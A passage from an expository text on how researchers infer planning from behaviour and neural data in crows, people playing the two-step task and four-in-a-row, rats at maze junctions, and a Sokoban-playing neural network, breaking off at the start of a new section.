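A better method is to compare how probable each explanation makes the results. For Boeckle's crows, one explanation is matching, in which a crow has an 80% chance of picking the tool for the apparatus it has seen. The other is random choice among the five objects on offer. A correct choice is four times as probable under matching (0.8 against 0.2), and a wrong choice is four times as probable under random choice. Neptune's nine correct choices and one mistake therefore favour matching by 4^8, or 65,536 to one. Triton's and Uranus's scores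 each favour matching by 256 to one, and Saturn's favours random choice by 256 to one.

The same calculation can't distinguish a crow that plans from one whose memory merely prompts it to take the stone, because both might choose correctly 80% of the time. As with Raby's jays, testing more birds in the same way wouldn't help. Following Morgan's Canon would mean accepting the memory explanation, although the data don't support it over planning.

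Destroying the apparatus would help distinguish a crow that plans from one that is prompted. Suppose that a planning crow would then take the apple 80% of the time and the stone otherwise, while a prompted crow would still take the stone 80% of the time and the apple otherwise. Each apple taken would multiply the odds in favour of planning by four, so five in a row would multiply them by about a thousand. Each stone taken would divide the odds by four.

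Those figures depend on the 80% being right. Boeckle's crows ignored the apple throughout the experiment, so even a crow that plans might leave it on the tray. Before running the test, the researchers would have to check how often the crows take the apple when none of the tools is useful, and state both predictions. They would also have to allow for results that neither explanation predicts well, such as a crow that sees the broken platform and takes nothing.

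## People whose planning is inferred from their choices in games

Boeckle's crows made ten choices each, but people will make hundreds in one session, which gives researchers much more data for comparing rival explanations. Researchers write each possible way of choosing as a set of formulas, then calculate how probable a person's actual choices would be under each set. This avoids the problems with self-reports because nobody has to ask the person anything. But the answer depends on which formulas the researchers thought of.

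### Two choices and a coin

The most widely used game of this kind is the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people play 201 rounds each in a brain scanner. In each round, a player first chose between two Tibetan characters and then arrived at one of two second stages, which had different colours. There the player chose between two more options and won a pound coin or nothing. (Players kept a fifth of their winnings.)

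One character, A, led to the pink second stage 70% of the time (its common transition) and to the blue second stage 30% of the time (its rare transition). The other character, B, led to blue 70% of the time and to pink 30% of the time. Players knew that these chances were fixed and that each character mostly led to one colour, but they had to find out which. The chance of winning with each second-stage option drifted between 25% and 75%, so players also had to keep learning what the options were worth.

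Suppose a player chooses A, arrives at blue by a rare transition, and wins. Until then, the player valued everything at 0.5, and each outcome moves a value a fifth of the way towards 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. A model-free player gives A the credit, so A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, and the player will probably choose A again. A model-based player gives blue the credit and works out what that means for the first choice:

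value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

This player will probably switch to B, because B is the better way to get back to blue. The other kinds of round can be worked out in the same way:

| Last round | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeats | repeats |
| Rare transition, win | repeats | switches |
| Common transition, loss | switches | switches |
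| Rare transition, loss | switches | repeats |

The drifting rewards do the same job as feeding the rat cheese in its home cage, but they do it again and again.

On average, the players' choices showed both patterns. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues found the model-free pattern in 14 of the 17 people and the model-based pattern in 10; 7 people showed both.

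To estimate the mixture, they assumed that each player combined two sets of values:

combined value = *w* × model-based value + (1 − *w*) × model-free value

A player with a *w* of 1 is purely model-based, and one with a *w* of 0 is purely model-free. Like Lind's simulated animals, the modelled player chooses at random but favours the higher value:

probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

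The larger β is, the more consistently the player picks the better option. A computer then searches for the values of *w*, β and other settings, such as the speed of learning, that make the player's whole series of choices most probable. The median *w* was 0.39, and half the players had a *w* between 0.29 and 0.59.

One round gives very little evidence about *w*. In the example above, if β is 5 (close to the median in the study), a purely model-free player repeats A 62% of the time and a purely model-based player 45% of the time. A switch is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely from the model-based player (55% against 38%). Estimates can be unstable even after 200 rounds. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (2019), Shahar, Hauser and colleagues tried to improve them by fitting response times along with choices.

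The scans gave some independent support for the estimates. Players whose choices gave a higher *w* also tended to show more model-based influence in the activity of the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. With 17 people, this is modest evidence, and it doesn't show that the brain has two separate systems whose outputs are mixed at the end. Daw and colleagues had expected this region to carry a purely model-free signal, and they suggest that model-based predictions may help train habits.

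### A habit with the signs of a plan

A low *w* doesn't mean that a person can't plan, partly because planning gives almost no advantage in this game. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated players tuned to win as often as possible. The model-free player won 55.8% of rounds and the model-based player 55.7%, while a player choosing at random won half. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same lack of advantage. People may also adjust how much they plan. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) argues that the demands of the environment guide which kind of control people use.

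One remedy is to change the game so that planning is worth the effort. In Akam and colleagues' version, common transitions happened 80% of the time, and there was no second choice. One colour gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped every 50 rounds. The model-based player now won 65% of rounds, compared with 59% for the simple model-free player.

But the usual analysis now made the model-free player look partly model-based. When this player made the correct first choice, it usually already strongly preferred that option, so it was likely to repeat it. Correct choices also led more often to a common transition with a win, or a rare one with a loss. The player therefore tended to repeat its choice after those rounds, even though it ignored the transition. Adding a term to the analysis corrects this. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of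 two-stage task results*, also warned that small changes to the game can make purely model-free players show the model-based pattern.

A different kind of habit is harder to detect. Akam and colleagues simulated a player that treats the way each round ends as a cue for its next choice, as a rat might learn to press one lever when a light is on and another when it is off. The player acquires four rules by model-free learning. It chooses A after a win in pink or a loss in blue, and B after a win in blue or a loss in pink. It switches to B after the rare win in the example, as a planner would, and its choices match the model-based column in every row of the table. Yet it never predicts where A or B will lead, and only looks up the choice for each cue, like the table agent in the cheese maze.

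This player can be distinguished from a model-based planner because it considers only the last round, whereas the planner is also influenced by earlier ones. Akam and colleagues therefore built a better imitation of a planner, which keeps a running estimate of which colour is rewarded more often. It usually chooses A when the estimate favours pink and B when it favours blue. Its choices looked much like the planner's, and it won about as often. The researchers could tell the two apart by fitting both models to simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds, but the differences were small, and they expect it to be harder with real players.

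Akam and colleagues don't think this explains most of the results from people, who usually play about 200 rounds after hearing how the game works. In one study, though, people with a lot of extra training still made choices that looked model-based while doing a demanding second task, which normally interferes with such choices. They may have switched from planning to following a rule like the impostor's.

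The best protection is to reverse the transitions from time to time, as *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* did in a version for animals. If B now usually leads to pink, a win in blue is a reason to choose A, and the old rules lead to the wrong choice. A planner only has to learn the new transitions to choose correctly.

### Stored predictions

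The successor representation is an intermediate case, in which an agent stores predictions about where it will end up. For each place, it keeps a list of how often it can expect to visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. It combines this list with what each place is worth now:

value of a place = sum over later places of (expected visits × present reward there)

According to *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, an agent of this kind can quickly recalculate its values when rewards change, although it can learn the list of visits by model-free methods. In the cheese maze, its list records that turning left leads to cheese. After the cheese meal, it lowers the value of cheese from 10 to 1 and turns right on the first run, so the devaluation test can't distinguish it from a model-based agent.

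An agent that relies on a list of expected visits has trouble when a route changes. The list comes from past journeys, so if a door in the left corridor now leads somewhere else, the entry for the start of the maze stays wrong until the agent makes the journey again or updates the list in some other way. A model-based agent only needs to learn where the door now leads.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how Momennejad and colleagues (2017) used this difference to test people. People first saw two sequences of three items, each followed by a different reward, such as 10 for the first sequence and 1 for the second. They then saw the sequences only from the second item onward. In one condition, the rewards had changed places. In the other, the third items had changed places, each keeping its old reward. In both conditions, the starting item of the first sequence now led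 to 1 and that of the second sequence led to 10. Finally, people said which starting item they preferred.

| Agent | After the rewards change places | After the routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | keeps its old preference | keeps its old preference |
| Successor representation | changes its preference | keeps its old preference |
| Model-based | changes its preference | changes its preference |

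*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people had difficulty with the changed routes, as expected if they were using a successor representation. This suggests that some choices that look model-based rely on stored predictions. But a model-based person who hadn't learned the new routes properly would make the same mistake, so it matters whether people knew the routes as well as they knew the rewards.

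Whether an agent with a successor representation plans depends on how we read the three conditions. When it chooses, the agent compares actions by where they are likely to lead and what that is worth now. Bush and colleagues let an agent predict by any means, so looking up a stored prediction might count. Someone who thinks planning requires working through the steps at the time of choice would disagree. People on both sides can still agree about everything the agent does, including the mistakes it will make when a route changes.

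### Magic carpets

The mixture in the two-step task may also arise because some players don't understand the game. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare recall designing a two-step game to study habits and finding that rewards sometimes had a negative effect, which neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the game.

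*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020) describes an experiment in which two researchers rewrote the task's instructions as a story, an idea taken from a version for children. Players took the role of musicians in a land of magic carpets, where genies on two mountains might pay them for a song. The story gave a physical cause for each transition between the task's stages. The researchers report that people given these fuller instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning.

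They also used simulations to show how a misunderstanding can look like a habit. Suppose a player thinks that the first character can be lucky in itself, whatever colour comes next. After the rare win with A, this player predicts that A will win again and chooses it again. The choice follows from a prediction, but it matches the model-free column, and a player who held this belief only some of the time would get an intermediate *w*. The fitting procedure finds the best mixture of its two formulas, so it will produce a *w* even for a player who uses neither.

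Others have repeated the experiment with less clear-cut results. *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations* (2023) confirms that the better instructions made choices more model-based. But a win still made people more likely to repeat their first choice, especially when each option always appeared in the same position, so that players could link it to one hand movement. Misunderstanding alone wouldn't obviously explain why position mattered. Some of the apparent habit seems to have been confusion and some real habit, and the usual *w* doesn't separate them.

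### Four in a row

A player in the two-step task never has to think more than two steps ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a larger version of noughts and crosses to find out how far ahead people can look. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but there are about 1.2 × 10^16 possible positions in which the game isn't over.

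Their model of a player first estimates the value of a board position with a heuristic, a weighted count of features such as unfinished rows. It then improves that estimate by searching. In the researchers' illustration, black's most promising move starts with a value of 2.3. The model searches three replies by white, which would leave black with 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. White can be expected to choose the first, so the value of black's move drops to 0.3 and the model switches to another move. The search continues in this way, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look bad. This process meets all three conditions for planning.

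The model also makes mistakes, because its values contain random noise and before each search it leaves out some features of the board, as an inattentive player might overlook them.

The researchers measure planning depth from how the fitted model plays. They fit the weights, the noise, the rate of oversights, the size of the search and the threshold for dropping moves, then let the model play. Its planning depth is the length of the line of best moves that its search produces. Planning depth can be inferred from a player's moves because different weaknesses lead to different mistakes. An attentive player who plans only a short way ahead blocks a row of three but falls into a trap that takes several moves to close, while a careless player who plans further ahead sometimes misses the row of three.

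In the first experiment, 40 people played each other. The researchers fitted the model to four-fifths of each person's moves and used it to predict the rest, repeating this with a different fifth held out each time until they had predicted all the moves. The model picked the square the person chose 41% of the time, far more often than guessing would. The researchers also compared it with 22 alternatives, some of which lacked one of its parts, and found that predicting people's choices well required the features, the search and the oversights.

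Thirty other people then played five sessions against a computer. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their oversights became less frequent. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use, enough to expect a score of about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attribute 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth rose by nearly one move between their first twenty games and games 81 to 100. Both groups also played faster as they improved, so they weren't planning further just by taking longer.

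### Clocks and eyes

A model can predict people's moves well without searching the way they do, so van Opheusden and colleagues also tested theirs on response times, which they hadn't used to fit it. If people search as the model does, they should take longer over positions in which it searches more. For this test, the researchers added a rule that stops the search once further work is unlikely to change the decision. Predicted and actual response times had an average correlation of 0.35, so the model explained about an eighth of the variation. This supports the model, but many other models would also predict that people take longer over difficult positions.

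Eye movements are more specific evidence, because they show where a player is looking before anything happens there. Ten people played while a camera tracked their eyes. The squares they looked at correlated with the squares the model visited in its search, at 0.54 on average. The researchers found that this correlation depended on lines of search that occasionally went seven moves deep, which is evidence against the possibility that people looked at those squares only because they were good places to move, without imagining a sequence of moves.

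The most direct check was to limit the time people had to plan. When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated planning depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if it measures how much they plan, but they didn't play any better. According to the fitted model, people with more time also overlooked more, which cancelled the benefit. This explanation may be right, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result.

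### What a fitted depth means

Most people plan four to six moves ahead, according to the model. That is deeper than earlier studies found and deeper than the players themselves tended to report. The players may have been wrong, but van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons not to take the number literally. First, noise builds up along each line of play, so the model's plans are firm for the first few moves and loose for later ones. Second, the basic model stops searching at random times, often after its decision is settled. A rule that stops the search earlier gives a lower estimated depth, and people's choices don't show exactly when they stop searching.

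Planning depth has no single agreed meaning. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) uses a puzzle in which people trace a path through a grid and collect gems without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem can lead to a dead end. The researchers define depth as the number of gems, from one to eight, that a person takes into account, so a depth of five there is not the same quantity as a depth of five on van Opheusden's board. Experience with a game may also affect how people plan. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) compares a model of newcomers with an expert model that searches about five moves deep, a setting taken from people who had played four-in-a-row for hours. It argues that newcomers don't search this way.

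Suppose one model estimates that a novice looks five moves ahead and an expert six, while another, which stops searching sooner, estimates three and four. If both predict the players' moves equally well, there is no reason to prefer either pair of estimates, but the expert looks further ahead in both. The results for four-in-a-row are roughly similar. Estimated depth increased with expertise across a range of stopping thresholds and several other changes to the model, although the estimates themselves changed.

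Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share an assumption. The versions of van Opheusden's model without search predicted people's moves worse, but they used much the same features as the full model, and the researchers admit that people might use features nobody has thought of. A player who knew more patterns might need less search, just as Akam's impostor did not need to predict transitions. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two are hard to separate, since van Opheusden and colleagues found that experts were also better at remembering the features that matter, which may help them evaluate positions faster and so search further.

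Researchers can at least find out how much their models leave unexplained. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) trained networks on a very large number of people's moves to estimate how well any model could predict them. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* (2024) applies a similar idea to the two-step task, to separate randomness in players' choices from faults in the model. A search model that predicts choices much less accurately than the network is missing something, but even if it predicts them equally well, a model without search could still match it.

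Changing a game's rules might help show whether players work out sequences of moves or rely on learned patterns. For example, researchers could tell experienced players that diagonal rows no longer count. Players who work out sequences should almost immediately stop trying to win on diagonals and start setting traps that depend on the new rule. Those who rely on learned patterns should be able to ignore a finished diagonal, but should keep making moves that used to prepare one.

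## Rats that pause at a junction: reading a plan from brain activity

People playing four in a row look at squares where they may be thinking of moving. Similarly, a rat at a maze junction will sometimes stop and turn its head towards one arm and then the other, perhaps several times, before setting off. Edward Tolman discussed this behaviour as vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying the arms in its head instead of walking down them.

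*A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes a study in which Tolman's rats had to learn that a black door led to a reward and a white door to an empty room. The rats looked back and forth more as they began to learn, and less once their performance levelled off. This pattern fits deliberation, which is most useful before an animal has formed a habit, but the rats may only have been checking which door was black.

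Later experiments gave better reasons to suspect deliberation. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats looked back and forth more before they found the reward than on repeated trials afterwards. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* reports that the behaviour returns when experimenters move the reward to the other arm. Hasz and Redish (2018) gave rats a version of the two-step task. Their *Corrigendum*, which corrects a sentence that stated the opposite, reports that the rats looked back and forth less at the first choice point as they repeated a choice. At the second choice point, they looked back and forth more only after an unexpected transition.

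The neuroscientist David Redish interprets the behaviour as deliberation partly because it is slow, and searching through possible futures takes time. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* notes that rats and mice take longer over offers they are only just willing to accept or refuse. People in a virtual maze also pause and turn more over such offers.

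But a model-free rat might hesitate in the same places. If its stored scores for left and right are 8 and 7.9, small random changes could favour one arm and then the other, and the rat might turn its head towards each in turn. After the reward moves, the score for the old arm falls and the score for the new one rises, so the two will be close for a while. Redish and others recorded brain activity in hesitating rats to find out whether they were thinking about the arms.

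### Reading a position from place cells

The hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory, contains neurons called place cells. Each fires mostly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers first record how often each cell fires at each place as the rat moves around. Then they can take a fraction of a second of activity and calculate which place would best account for it. The usual method assumes that the cells fire independently and that every place is equally likely in advance:

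probability of a place ∝ (product over cells of *f*^*s*) × *e*^(−sum over cells of *f*)

Here *f* is the number of spikes expected from a cell at that place, and *s* is the number it fired. Suppose a rat is standing at a junction, and researchers record three of its cells for a tenth of a second:

| Cell | Expected at the junction | Expected in the left arm | Expected in the right arm | Spikes recorded |
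|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

The expected spikes add up to 2.2 at every place, so the last factor makes no difference. The first factor is 2², or 4, for the left arm and 0.1², or 0.01, for each of the other places. The left arm is therefore 400 times as probable as the junction, where the rat actually is.

Two stray spikes could produce this result, so researchers look for several decoded positions in a row that trace a path. These sequences are of two main kinds, theta sweeps and replay. Theta sweeps occur while a rat is moving, when a rhythm called theta runs through its hippocampus at about eight cycles a second. In each cycle, the decoded position tends to start near the rat and run ahead of it. Replay happens mostly when the rat is still, often during short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. *Imagination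 as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* explains that cells which fired one after another along a route fire again in a similar order during replay, within tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The rat would need seconds to run that far.

The decoder can normally output only places the rat has visited. If the activity represented a point in mid-air to the left of the track, the decoder would still output the piece of track that fitted best.

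### Down one arm and then the other

In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus of rats in mazes with T-shaped choice points. As a rat decided which way to go, the position decoded from this activity moved forward down one path and then the other. It moved ahead of the rat more than behind it, so the activity was not simply a memory of the corridor the rat had just left.

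Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a more regular pattern. As rats approached a fork, hippocampal activity switched between representing the two upcoming paths about eight times a second. An animal comparing two options might well produce this pattern.

*Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) studied replay in an open space instead of on a track. Four rats searched an arena two metres square with 36 wells that could hold a reward. One well, the home well, held the reward on every other trial. On the trials in between, the rat had to find a reward in a randomly chosen well, so its trips home started from many places. The home well changed between the two recording sessions, and the researchers recorded 80 to 263 cells at a time.

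The replayed sequences predicted the path the rat was about to take, even when it had never gone from that starting place to that goal. In those cases, a recording of an earlier trip could not have contained the whole route. In a commentary, Schmidt and Redish call the sequences "planning events" and ask what other parts of the brain, such as the prefrontal cortex, are doing at the time.

All three studies support the claim that the activity represents places ahead of the rat. Pfeiffer and Foster's results also support the claim that it varies with the rat's upcoming choice. But none of these recordings can establish that the choice depends on the activity, meaning that the rat would have chosen differently if the activity had been different. Another part of the brain might choose the home well first, and the hippocampus might only reflect that decision.

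A rat can plan without its brain activity differing according to the choice it is about to make. If it considers both arms before every choice, its activity will represent both, whichever one it takes. Activity that does predict the choice isn't enough to show planning either. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that cells in both regions predict a rat's choice well above chance while it is still on the central stem. But when a rat has to alternate between left and right, its last turn determines its next one, so a decoder that seems to detect the next turn may be detecting a memory of the last.

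### Sweeps that alternate everywhere

In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded 384 to 1,522 cells at a time in 16 rats, mostly while the rats searched for crumbs in a box 1.5 metres square. The cells were in and beside the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus. The box had no junctions, but the sweeps still alternated, going forward and to the left in one theta cycle and forward and to the right in the next. Three successive sweeps alternated in direction 80% of the time, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the directions.

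The sweeps also went to places where the rats had never been and could not go, such as the empty space beside a raised track. The sweeps kept alternating in the dark and during REM sleep, when the rats had no junction to consider. Vollan and colleagues simulated an agent that aimed each sweep where it would overlap least with the previous ones, and it soon began alternating too. The researchers suggest that the sweeps sample the surroundings efficiently.

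The researchers also recorded place cells in eight rats. The place-cell sweeps were 27 cm long on average and pointed about 21° to one side of the rat's head, so they ended about 25 cm ahead and 10 cm to the side. On a track 10 cm wide, such a sweep would end past the edge. A decoder limited to positions on the track would have to assign the sweep to one of them, and near a fork the best match might be in the left or right arm.

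Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated sweeps that ran in straight lines, 20° to either side of forward, and ignored the shape of the maze. The decoder still reported sweeps that turned down one arm and then the other. They then analysed Vollan's recordings from an M-shaped maze. The hippocampal activity alternated at the fork, with matching activity in and beside the entorhinal cortex about 30 to 40 milliseconds earlier. It also alternated on the way back, when the rat always had to turn into the central arm, and even at most of the outer corners, where there was only one way to go.

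If the alternation reflected a comparison of options, it should have weakened where the rat had nothing to compare. The result undermines the planning interpretation of Kay's sweeps, which Nakano and colleagues say did not predict the rats' choices anyway. But the recordings from the M-shaped maze come from a single rat, and a brain could still use automatic sweeps to inform a choice.

Vollan's rats were mostly looking for scattered crumbs, so the study couldn't show much about how sweeps behave when a rat has a fixed goal. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026), Yu, Ji and colleagues analysed recordings from five rats crossing a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms towards a remembered goal. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds, then the experimenters raised two neighbouring platforms and the rat chose one. The rat therefore often had to move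 in a different direction from the goal.

The 137,651 sweeps pointed more towards the goal than in the direction the rat was moving or facing. In the four rats that learned a new goal, the sweeps pointed more towards it than towards the old one. During the last five seconds of the wait, they also pointed towards the goal more consistently before the rat chose the nearer platform than before it chose wrongly. This difference remained after Yu and colleagues accounted for rats making more mistakes far from the goal. With five rats, however, it was only moderately reliable, and greater attentiveness might produce both clearer sweeps and better choices.

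During the wait, the rat did not know which two platforms would come up, so it could not yet have been comparing them. The direction of its sweeps was also unrelated to the direction in which it moved next. Like a compass needle, the sweeps indicated a direction rather than a route. They represent an outcome and could guide the choice, which is enough for a plan in the sense used here, but they don't show that the rat evaluated anything.

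These results are compatible with Vollan's if the same circuit alternates the direction of its sweeps by default and points them towards a goal when there is one. Yu and colleagues built a model that does this. They also reanalysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings and found that sweeps pointed to the home well more strongly on trips home than during searches for a random reward. But *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* reports that rats learning a goal represented it in ripples without goal-oriented theta sequences, so the effect may depend on the task or on how long the rats have trained.

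Nakano and colleagues propose a maze shaped like an F, in which both choice arms branch off the same side of the stem. If the sweeps still switch between the two arms, a fixed alternation between left and right can't explain the switching. If they don't switch, but the rats choose as well as they do in a T-shaped maze, the rats probably don't need sweeps that switch between the arms to choose.

### Replay that doesn't match the next choice

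There is stronger evidence that replay is planning than that automatic sweeps are, because the sequences Pfeiffer and Foster recorded led to the right place. In 2021, Gillespie and colleagues tested the link between replay and planning with a task that encouraged replay just before rats had to choose from memory. The rats' replays were unrelated to their next choices. They mostly replayed places where they had found rewards before and places they had not visited recently.

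This preference may exist because replaying neglected places protects old memories, which a network can overwrite when it learns something new. *The hippocampus as a generative model* suggests that replay trains the brain's model of the world for later use instead of determining the next choice.

Another possibility is that replay updates the stored values a rat later uses to choose. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, tested how well four versions of a learning model predicted rats' choices over several days. One had no replay, one replayed experiences at random, one favoured rewarded experiences, and one favoured experiences where the reward differed from what the rat expected. The last predicted best, and recordings from the hippocampus and ventral striatum also supported it.

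A rat that learned this way would have made its predictions before it reached the junction. This is background planning, which Bush and colleagues' definition excludes.

Defenders of planning can reasonably reply to Gillespie's result that imagining a path can put an animal off it. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes a rat that twice replayed a path up an arm where it would get a shock, and then took the safe arm. Suppose a rat has a 50% chance of going to a place if it doesn't replay the path there. If half of its replays raise that chance to 80% and the other half lower it to 20%, the rat still goes there 50% of the time on average, so replay looks irrelevant even though it changes the odds of every choice. To detect the effect, researchers need to know which places the rat now wants to reach.

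That reply doesn't work in every case. In the shock experiment, the vast majority of replays happened at the main reward site between trials, and very few happened at the choice points. According to the study, this makes them unlikely to underlie route planning.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, show how replay could guide choices. Their artificial agent can either act or run a rollout, which simulates a sequence of actions drawn from the agent's current tendencies. The result feeds back into the network and can change the agent's next action. Because a rollout takes time, the agent has to learn when to use one. But the researchers built rollouts into the agent for planning, so the model shows that replay could serve planning, not that it does so in rats.

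Replay may also serve different purposes at different times. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, four rats had to learn that a different side now gave the larger reward. Replay predicted their later choices around the day they began to update their memory, but not on the day before. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After the outcome, people replayed a path more if they had visited it less in the recent past. Pfeiffer and Foster may therefore have recorded replay that served one purpose, and Gillespie replay that served another.

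### Disturbing the hippocampus

To find out whether a choice depends on this activity, researchers have to disturb it. The crudest way is to destroy the hippocampus. When Bett and colleagues did this with ibotenic acid, rats chose less accurately in a task where the location of the reward kept changing. Accurate choices in that task therefore depend on the hippocampus, but a rat without one might fail because it can't remember where the reward was. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the choices depend on sweeps or replay specifically.

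The hippocampus may not be necessary for every choice that looks planned. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without it. A new route is good evidence against a fixed habit, so either another part of the brain can plan the route or the animal needs only a sense of the goal's direction.

Other researchers briefly disturb the activity. Nakano and colleagues describe two studies of the medial septum, a region that helps drive the theta rhythm. Quirk and colleagues found that disturbing it impaired rats only when they were on the return arm, not on the central arm heading for the choice. Zhang and colleagues found that stimulating it on the central arm had no effect on performance, but stimulating it in a waiting area reduced ripples and accuracy.

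If rats chose by comparing theta sweeps on the way to the junction, disturbing theta there should have made their choices worse. These results are therefore evidence against the idea that rats choose this way, but they are not conclusive. A rat may have decided before it entered the central arm, and after long training it may not need to deliberate. The effect in the waiting area could mean that ripples help a rat plan, or that they help it remember where it has just been.

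Ripple disruption can be more precise. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, researchers gave four rats a brief electrical pulse each time they detected a ripple while the rats slept or rested after learning. This interfered with the rats' usual ability to learn new material quickly, so later behaviour depended on activity around the ripples. Because the pulses came during rest and not at the time of choice, the experiment supports a role in memory.

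Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that rats' replay can occur without ripples. So if a rat still chooses well after researchers have disrupted all its ripples, it may have used the replays that remained.

### What a recording at the junction leaves open

When a rat pauses at a junction and looks left, recordings often show brain activity that represents the end of the left arm, which a film of the rat can't show. The rat therefore represents more than what is in front of it. It is still unsettled whether the rat chooses by evaluating what it represents, because sweeps can arise automatically, replay can serve memory, and no disruption described here removed only the representation of one option just before a choice.

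A stricter version of the cheese maze experiment could repeat the cheese meal and the swap while recording from the rat's hippocampus and ventral striatum at the junction. If the rat is evaluating its options, activity in the striatum before it moves should track the current value of the reward in whichever arm the hippocampus represents. Interrupting only the activity for the water arm should make the rat choose wrongly more often. The interruption should matter much less on a familiar run before the meal, when the rat could rely on habit.

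## Networks that play Sokoban and chess without an explicit search

Researchers can routinely do experiments on artificial networks that nobody can yet do on a rat's brain, such as removing a single option just before a choice. They can read every number that a network computes, change any of them, and rerun the same moment with everything else unchanged.

A conventional chess program plans because its programmers wrote a search into it. Networks without a built-in search are more like the jays and ravens, because nobody knows in advance whether they plan. If they do, they must have learned to plan during training.

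### A puzzle with no way back

In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. Researchers mostly use levels with an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets. A player who always goes for the nearest target may make a level unsolvable without noticing until many moves later.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. Its memory has the same layout as the board, so each square has its own list of numbers in each layer. The network updates this memory several times before every move, and a square's new numbers depend mainly on its old ones and those of its neighbours. The most studied version has three layers and makes three updates per move. It learned from reward alone: 10 for solving a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target,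 minus 1 for pushing a box off one, and a small penalty for each step. The training was model-free, and the designers built no part of the network to predict the next board.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Block would presumably have said that it depends on how the network produces its behaviour. They looked for three abilities they would expect in a planner: coping with new situations, learning from few examples, and making good use of extra time.

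DRC had all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in component for imagining future moves. When the researchers trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was just 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. It also did well on levels with seven boxes instead of four. To test whether it benefited from extra time, the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler network gained nothing from waiting.

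The first two results are evidence against a lookup table, but not against heuristics, since good rules about walls and corners would also work in new levels. The benefit of waiting suggests planning more strongly, because a simple rule gives the same answer however long the agent looks at the board, but some heuristics also take several rounds of computation. For example, a network might mark the squares from which a box could never reach a target, working outwards from the corners one square at a time. It would play better after waiting, without having represented any of its future actions.

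### Arrows on the board

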